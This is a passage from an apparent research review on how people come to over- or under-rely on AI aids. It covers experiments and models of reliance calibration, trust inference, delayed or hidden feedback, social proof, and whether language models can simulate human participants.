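Okamura and Yamada's experiment resembles the falling-reliability example. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and, at each checkpoint, either inspected the image for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a storm began and its reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. Participants were told that people average 75% alone, but they scored 80 to 90%.

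The warning rule flagged a person who chose the drone while it was the less accurate of the two, if they had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups saw different kinds of warnings, and one group saw none. Of the 194 people who joined, 116 completed enough checkpoints for the analysis.

| | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy, good weather | Accuracy, storm |
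|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 15% | 22% | 86% | 60% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 87% | 72% |

The written warning, which said that the choice "might not be a good idea", clearly changed what people did and improved their ability to tell roads with potholes from roads without. But the differences in overall accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. Most people without a warning kept using the drone despite the indicator, which suggests that showing people an aid's current reliability is not always enough.

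Okamura and Yamada did not measure lead time, and their method detects over-reliance after it has begun, though it can do so quickly. According to their table, between 48% and 78% of people in the warning groups had a warning at the third checkpoint of the storm, although the text says that warnings could start only at the fourth. The accuracy monitor with a limit of 9 would need about 12 decisions at 60% accuracy, more than the nine storm checkpoints in the analysis. But their rule does not model how people learn, and it is quick because the experimenters knew the drone's reliability, which they had set themselves.

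### Pred-RC: predicting the next choice with and without a cue

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes Pred-RC, a system that predicts whether a person will rely on an AI before they choose. Before each task, Pred-RC decides whether to show the person the AI's confidence. A neural network uses the person's history, including earlier tasks, choices and cues, to predict the probability that they will hand the next task to the AI. It makes this prediction twice, once with the confidence cue and once without.

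Pred-RC then compares both predictions with the AI's estimated chance of success. If the AI has an 85% chance of success and the person has a 35% chance of using it without the cue and a 66% chance with it, the cue brings the two closer together, so Pred-RC shows it. A threshold controls how much improvement justifies a cue. (The printed formula has its inequality the wrong way round, judging by Fukuchi and Yamada's own description of the threshold.)

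Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on data from 151 people, who each saw 60 distorted images of letters and digits and chose whether to read each one themselves or leave it to an AI. The AI read about 90% of one type of image correctly, 60% of a second type and none of two others. In cross-validation, the network predicted 81.6% of choices. This figure may be slightly optimistic because it is the best result over 50 rounds of training. Many participants had noticed which images the AI could read. Of the 45 later participants who commented, 21 mentioned visual features such as a blue background. A rule based only on the type of image might therefore have come close to the network's score, but Fukuchi and Yamada report no simpler predictor for comparison.

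Fukuchi and Yamada then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people. They used an F-score to measure how well people's choices to use the AI matched the cases it could solve. Among people who had seen cues at random, the score fell as the number of cues fell. With Pred-RC it stayed about the same, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. However, the comparison group was the people whose data had trained the network, so they did not assign people at random to the two methods.

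In one of Fukuchi and Yamada's examples, the network's forecast was wrong when a correct one would have mattered most. A participant used the AI for three images, saw it fail each time and did the fourth alone. For the fifth, the network still gave a probability of about 96% that the participant would use the AI. The participant did not, although the AI would have been right. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate blue backgrounds with reliance and gave too little weight to the recent failures.

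Pred-RC predicts reliance and separately estimates the AI's reliability, so it is closer to a real forecast than the drone rule. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that it leaves out the person's own ability. Its target, reliance that matches the AI's reliability, can also be wrong. In the falling-reliability example, a person who used the 60% aid on a random 60% of cases would meet that target but be right only 66% of the time, compared with 75% alone. This mattered less in their experiment, where the AI's chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%. They predicted only one choice ahead, kept the AI's abilities fixed and did not measure lead time over an accuracy monitor.

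### Acting on trust, and trying to infer it

*Adjust for Trust* tested what an assistant can achieve when it is given the user's trust level. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the last rating was below 5, the assistant added reasons supporting its next answer. In a separate experiment, it added reasons against its next answer if the last rating was above 8.

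The trust ratings helped predict the next decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% when trust was high. Showing supporting reasons on every problem worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy, which is some evidence that timing matters.

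The study also tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, using 45 sessions to develop five methods and 30 others to test them. In the test sessions, a delta rule applied to the AI's successes and failures had a correlation of 0.43 with reported trust. The best method, a regression that estimated changes in trust, reached 0.51.

The study used F1 to score how well each method identified moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of flagged moments that are real with the share of real moments that the method flags. No method scored above 0.50. If 180 of the 900 test decisions came at moments of high trust, a method scoring 0.50 could have caught 90 of them, missed 90 and raised 90 false alarms. An assistant that acted on these estimates would often give the wrong kind of help.

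The study did not measure lead time. The assistant responded to a rating the person had just given, and it estimated the person's current trust, not their future trust. High trust also triggered counter-arguments whether or not the AI deserved that trust, so the method had no separate standard for judging when trust was too high.

An earlier study, *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), reported much better results. Its 30 participants defended cities from missiles with the help of five aiming agents, which differed in accuracy and in how predictable their errors were. Participants rated their trust in the agent after each 90-second round. The longer they had taken control from the agent, the lower their rating, with a rank correlation of −0.80. A regression predicting trust from control time, game performance, difficulty, workload, age and gender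 had an R² of 0.915.

That last figure is questionable. In the same table, age alone has an R² of 0.686 despite a correlation with trust of only 0.08, while control time, the variable most strongly correlated with trust, has an R² of 0.082 on its own. Both results could occur if the regressions had no constant term and R² compared their errors with those from predicting zero for everyone. If so, a rough calculation from the published averages puts the usual R² of the full model at about 0.7. Knowing only which of the five agents a person had just used would explain about as much of the variation.

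Daronnat and colleagues also inferred each rating from behaviour in the round that had just ended. They did not try to predict the next round, so there is no lead time to report. They also report no test on new people.

### Running both estimates side by side

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps running estimates of the user's trust and of the system's trustworthiness. It signals over-trust or under-trust when the two estimates differ by more than a threshold. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps.

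The chatbot would have signalled a problem on 103 of the 144 steps (71.5%), partly because its trustworthiness was initially set at 0.925, a value taken from the language model's score on a general knowledge test. Users' estimated trust started at an average of 0.658, so the system classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. A general test score is evidently a poor substitute for the aid's reliability on the specific task.

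Timing also caused a difficulty, because the system lowered its estimate of trustworthiness before the user saw a faulty answer but updated the user's trust only after the user had rated it. A step could therefore count as over-trust just because the user had not yet had a chance to react. A forecast scored this way would seem to give early warnings of problems that never existed.

Ding and colleagues cannot say how many of the signals were correct, because observers both chose the faults and scored trustworthiness. They propose replacing the observers with automatic measurement and testing it against known faults, which would be a step towards measuring false alarms and missed cases.

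A supervisor could also skip the forecast and test people directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes making an AI give a deliberately poor answer and flagging users who accept it. Because the investigator knows that the answer is worse than the user's own would have been, a drill can reveal over-reliance before a real failure does. But users will also learn from the drill. At a learning rate of 0.1, one planted failure lowers a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 90% to 81%, and a second in a row lowers it to 73%, so two drills could lead a person who is right 75% of the time to stop relying on an aid that is still good. Telling users afterwards that the failure was planted might prevent this, if they can disregard it.

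## When outcomes are hidden, delayed or learned from others

People at work often don't get immediate, accurate feedback on whether an AI aid was right, although forecasts of reliance usually assume they do. A lawyer may never notice that an AI's summary left out a clause, and a doctor may hear about a missed diagnosis months later. People still form expectations of the aid, partly by guessing how it did and partly by watching others use it.

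### How an undetected error becomes a success

Suppose an aid is right on four trials and wrong on the fifth, but the person doesn't notice the error. An instance-based model of this person records what they believe happened, so its memory holds one instance, "used the aid, and it was right," with five timestamps. The expected reliability is then exactly 1, whatever the decay, temperature or noise, because the memory contains no other outcome to average. If the person had noticed the error, the expected reliability would be 0.69 at a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the settings for all the calculations below.

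Activation depends on when something happened, so the false success is as easy to recall as a true one. Missing the error also distorts what the person expects of similar cases. If the fifth case was the only unusual one and the mismatch penalty is 1, noticing the error would have lowered the expectation for the next unusual case to 0.45. A person who missed it expects 1 for that case too, and will use the aid on the kind of case where it failed.

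Over many trials, an aid with reliability $r$ appears to have a reliability of

$$1 - e(1 - r)$$

to a person who notices a share $e$ of its errors. An aid that is right 70% of the time looks 88% reliable to someone who notices 40% of its errors. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would have to notice more than two-thirds of them before experience turned them away from this aid.

People can also mistake a correct answer for an error. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a person who is right 80% of the time judges the aid's answers against their own. A perfect aid seems right only 80% of the time. If the person and the aid err independently, an aid that is right 95% of the time seems right only 77% of the time. This person has no reason to prefer either aid to working alone, although both are more accurate than the person.

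### When the result is missing or late

If nobody checks an answer, the outcome is blank. Activation and similarity need only the date and the situation, but blending averages outcomes, so the modeller has to decide what an unchecked use leaves in memory. Suppose the person noticed the error on trial five and then has to use the aid 20 more times without finding out how it did. The table shows the expected reliability under three assumptions:

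| What each unchecked use leaves in memory | After trial 5 | After 20 unchecked uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| The reliability the person expected at the time | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| A success | 0.69 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the expectation rises only because the memory of the failure fades. In the second row, the person's own earlier expectations count as evidence, which slows the rise. The third row would show 0.97 even if all 20 answers had been wrong.

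In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulates users who give unchecked answers less weight than checked ones but tend to overrate the unchecked ones. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.534 when users did not see its errors and at 0.497 when checking revealed them.

An experiment could test which assumption fits people. Three groups would use an aid that is right 85% of the time, and the experimenter would reveal the outcomes of a random 10%, 50% or 100% of cases, depending on the group. If people store unchecked answers as successes, their estimates of the aid's accuracy should average about 98.5%, 92.5% and 85%, respectively. If they don't store unchecked answers, all three groups should average about 85%.

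Malloy, Hagmann and Gonzalez, in *Hierarchical Instance-Based Learning for Decision Making from Delayed Feedback*, distinguish clustered feedback, which gives the outcome of each decision after a delay, from aggregated feedback, which gives only an overall result for several decisions. With clustered feedback, the modeller can date each outcome to the decision or to when the person learned of it. If all five results arrive together just before trial six, the expected reliability is 0.69 under the first rule and 0.80 under the second. The second figure is higher because the failure no longer counts as more recent than the successes.

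The choice matters even more when an error is discovered long afterwards. Suppose a person has used the aid 25 times, thought it was right every time, and now learns that the fifth answer was wrong. In the 2003 version of the theory, people correct the stored case. The expected reliability falls from 1 to 0.97 if the corrected case keeps its old date, and to 0.89 if the news counts as a new failure.

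Aggregated feedback does not show which outcome belongs to which case. A monthly report that an aid was right 92% of the time would not show that it was right in only 40% of unusual cases. If the model assigns 0.92 to every case in the batch, it will also predict 0.92 for unusual cases, however large the mismatch penalty.

Delayed feedback also causes errors that no learning rule can prevent. Suppose a person who is right 75% of the time alone follows an aid whose reliability drops from 90% to 60%. If they learn each result 20 decisions late, they will make an average of three more errors than they would have made alone before they see any result from after the drop.

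### Language-model assistants

All of these problems affect people who use a language model for everyday work. Checking an answer takes effort, so a model of reliance needs at least three options: working alone, accepting the answer unchecked, and checking it. Biswas's simulated users have all three. What users learn depends on how often they check. If an assistant is right 85% of the time and the user checks one answer in ten, they will find, on average, only 1.5 of the 15 errors expected in 100 answers. Someone who counts unchecked answers as successes will see little reason to check more, so over-reliance can sustain itself, just as distrust can.

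Tasks also vary far more than in the experiments with ships or drones. Whether experience with one task carries over to another depends on which features the person stores. Suppose an assistant has correctly summarised 20 medical reports that the user supplied, and has then invented a legal reference. The user now asks it for a medical reference. The table shows the expected reliability for this request at a mismatch penalty of 1:

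| Feature stored with each experience | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| Topic (medicine or law) | 0.95 |
| Source (a supplied text or the assistant's training) | 0.71 |
| Both, or neither | 0.87 |

A user who remembers only the topic treats the request like the earlier medical work that went well, while one who remembers the source of the answer connects the request with the invented reference. Useful caution carries over only if the user stores a feature that the two tasks share and that is related to why the assistant fails.

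Users might also store how much help the assistant received. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, note that a partner's success under guidance is limited evidence about how it will perform on its own. How easily the user could check the answer should matter too, since an absence of known errors is weak evidence of accuracy when nobody could check the answers. A careful user ought to store these features, but the modeller still has to find out which ones people do store, for instance by asking them to think aloud, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did.

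Updates make a system's version a relevant feature. In the earlier example of a good aid that got worse after an update, the person took about 40 cases to stop using it. If each memory also includes the version, old successes count for less when the person judges the new version, and they stop using it after about 9 cases. This works only if the person knows about the update, and providers may not tell users about it. It also doesn't help before the first use of the new version, because every memory is then equally dissimilar to it and the old expectation carries over in full.

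### An experiment without feedback

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people use an AI when nobody tells them whether it was right. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI produces its recommendations.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents looked at a photograph of a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21," and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, which Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants.

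Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of rounds, and their final answers in 66.2%. Following the AI every time would have given 76.3%. Participants' accuracy showed no significant trend over the rounds, before or after revision, and they revised their answers in much the same way in both halves. They left 78.6% of their answers unchanged. Even when they made the largest revisions, they usually didn't adopt the AI's view. When they put the probability at 10% or less and the AI said "over," their average answer rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.

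An instance-based model predicts this absence of a trend if an unchecked recommendation leaves nothing in memory. But participants had one clue, which was whether the AI agreed with them. If they counted agreement as success, most of their learning would have happened in the first few rounds, and a test for a steady trend over 160 rounds could easily miss it.

Participants may have judged the AI's accuracy partly by how often it agreed with them. Its recommendation matched their first answer in 62.5% of rounds, and at the end they estimated that it had been right 67.6% of the time. Those who had been given the true figure of 76% still estimated 68.2%, compared with 67.0% for the others, so their own impressions may have outweighed what they had read. A better test would be whether participants who agreed with the AI more often also rated it as more accurate.

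Kovach and colleagues also looked at what happened after the AI seemed to make an obvious mistake. They counted a round as an apparent mistake if the AI contradicted a participant who was at least 90% sure, and the participant barely moved their answer despite having revised one before. In the next round, people revised their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other rounds. Most of that gap arose because people who rarely revise produced most of the apparent mistakes. After controls for the person, the round, the recommendation and the first answer, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The average movement towards the AI's recommendation was also 0.7 points smaller, and that difference was significant.

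These small effects are consistent with a memory model. After 100 rounds, the latest outcome has only about 5% of the weight in memory, so one apparent failure would lower the expected reliability by about 3 points. Based on how participants' use of the AI varied with their opinion of it, that drop would reduce the average revision by roughly 0.2 points, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

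A rule with no memory of earlier rounds predicted the revisions fairly well. If the AI's recommendation agrees with the side of 50% that the person is already on, the answer stays the same. If it disagrees, the person moves part of the way to 50%:

$$\text{final answer} = w \times \text{first answer} + (1 - w) \times 0.5$$

The best value of $w$ for the group was 0.44, so a first answer of 10% becomes 32% when the AI's answer is "over." On held-out answers, this rule had a mean squared error of 0.034, compared with 0.040 for a distorted form of Bayesian updating. But in a comparison of three rules, the Bayesian one was best for 38% of participants and this one for 28%. Still, where people get no feedback, modellers should check that a memory model predicts better than a fixed rule of this kind.

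### Watching an AI correct an expert

Sometimes people learn about an AI by watching someone else work with it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, showed 157 people a simulated meeting in which a human advisor helped them choose university courses. In half the conditions, the advisor at first missed an invalid choice. Then either the advisor found the error by checking a rule book, or an AI found it, automatically or at the advisor's request. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but none could check it independently.

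The advisor's error clearly lowered trust in the advisor. Without an AI, ratings fell from 84.6 to 63.9 out of 100. The AI did not gain trust by catching the error, and it made no significant difference whether it ran automatically or on request. Willingness to use the advisor again, on a seven-point scale, showed a possible cushioning effect:

| Who found the error | No error | Error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
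| Advisor, in the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, at the advisor's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The drops get smaller as the AI becomes more independent, but the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The finding that the AI gained no trust is weaker than it may appear, because only 109 participants rated the AI, and a study of that size could easily miss a gain of less than about half a standard deviation. Kim and colleagues' Bayesian analysis supports their null results on how the AI intervened, but it doesn't test whether catching an error raised trust in the AI. A learning model would also predict a small gain. If someone's starting belief in the AI is 70% and carries as much weight as 10 outcomes, one success raises it to only 73%.

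The participants never chose whether to use the AI and saw it in only one meeting. An instance-based model of repeated use would have to specify whether people remember such a meeting as the AI's success, the advisor's failure or both.

### When colleagues stop checking

Colleagues can also influence reliance without providing any evidence about the aid. Biswas explores this in a simulation with no human data. In each of 100 steps, 400 simulated people solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or check it. Their beliefs about the AI come from a Bayesian count of correct, partly correct and wrong answers, not from instance-based memory. Seeing neighbours accept answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive:

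$$U = \tau - c + s\pi$$

Here $U$ is the value of accepting an answer unchecked, $\tau$ is trust in the AI, $c$ is the cost of using it, $\pi$ is the share of neighbours who accepted an answer unchecked last time, and $s$ is the strength of this social proof. Behaviour can change even if trust stays the same. At the simulation's settings, if $s$ is 0.6 and half of the neighbours accept answers unchecked, the odds of doing so instead of checking rise about twentyfold.

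With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of decisions in which simulated people checked the AI's answer from 29% to 0.2%. Biswas's over-reliance score, which weights unchecked answers by how wrong they were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The model assumes that social proof favours unchecked use, so the direction of these changes isn't evidence that people behave this way. The comparison with other kinds of social influence is more informative. When simulated people shared only their experiences of the AI, their trust became more alike, but average over-reliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31.

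Biswas also simulated three remedies, starting from a social proof of 0.3:

| Change | Share who check | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.49 |
| Cheaper checking | 12% | not reported |
| Weaker social proof | 17% | 0.39 |
| Colleagues' checking made visible | 100% | 0.00 |

Making checking visible looks far more effective than the alternatives, but Biswas set its strength at 1.0, more than three times the strength of the social proof it was meant to counteract. It worked only partly at lower strengths.

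Social proof would also mislead a modeller who fits an instance-based model to one person's choices. Someone who accepts answers because their colleagues do would appear to have a high opinion of the AI. If the modeller forecasts that a few visible failures will change this person's behaviour, the forecast may be wrong because the person was following colleagues, not their own opinion of the AI. Collecting trust ratings as well as choices would help to separate the person's opinion from their colleagues' influence.

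### Whether language models can stand in for people

Experiments on reliance need many decisions from many people, so language models are an appealing substitute for human participants. Chu and Huang (2026) tested how seven language models rely on imperfect partners in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, check a partner's work or take over. The instructions gave the rules for how partners performed and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. Feedback arrived late in 74 of the scenarios.

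The models chose the best action in 81% to 99% of decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, got all three decisions right in 97% of scenarios. But a simulated user has to make the same mistakes people do, so high accuracy doesn't make a model a good one.

The weaker models did make mistakes, though not the same ones. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was to accept a small immediate loss to learn about a partner. Sol did so in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. A researcher who used these models as participants could conclude that people always explore or almost never do, depending on the model. In 32 other scenarios, checking was not worthwhile, yet Sonnet checked in 29. If real users check too little, as Biswas assumes they may, simulating them with Sonnet would hide the problem.

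Chu and Huang also changed the partner's record while keeping the model's earlier actions the same. In 36 such comparisons, Sonnet was always right about whether to change its choice, but its choices under both records were correct in only 86%. For example, after a partner failed, it switched to a more protective contract than the situation justified. A language model could likewise become more cautious after a failure, as people do, but by a different amount than people do.

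The evaluation had no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of these choices resemble people's. Its format also differs greatly from the situation that instance-based learning describes, because the models read the rules for partners' performance in advance, whereas people usually have to learn an aid's reliability by using it. Chu and Huang cite other studies that found similarities between models and people, including one in which both trusted the same text more when it was labeled as written by a human. That similarity does not establish that a model would react to an aid's repeated failures as a person would.

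Researchers could test this with the data of Kovach and colleagues by giving a language model the same photographs and recommendations and comparing its revisions with the participants'. To stand in for people, the model should leave about 79% of its answers unchanged and make its largest revisions when the AI contradicts a confident first answer. It should also reproduce the differences between people, which may be harder, since 377 runs of one model could vary much less than 377 participants. Even a close match would support using the model only for tasks without feedback. To replace people in studies of learning, it would also have to predict how their next choice changes after they see the AI succeed or fail.
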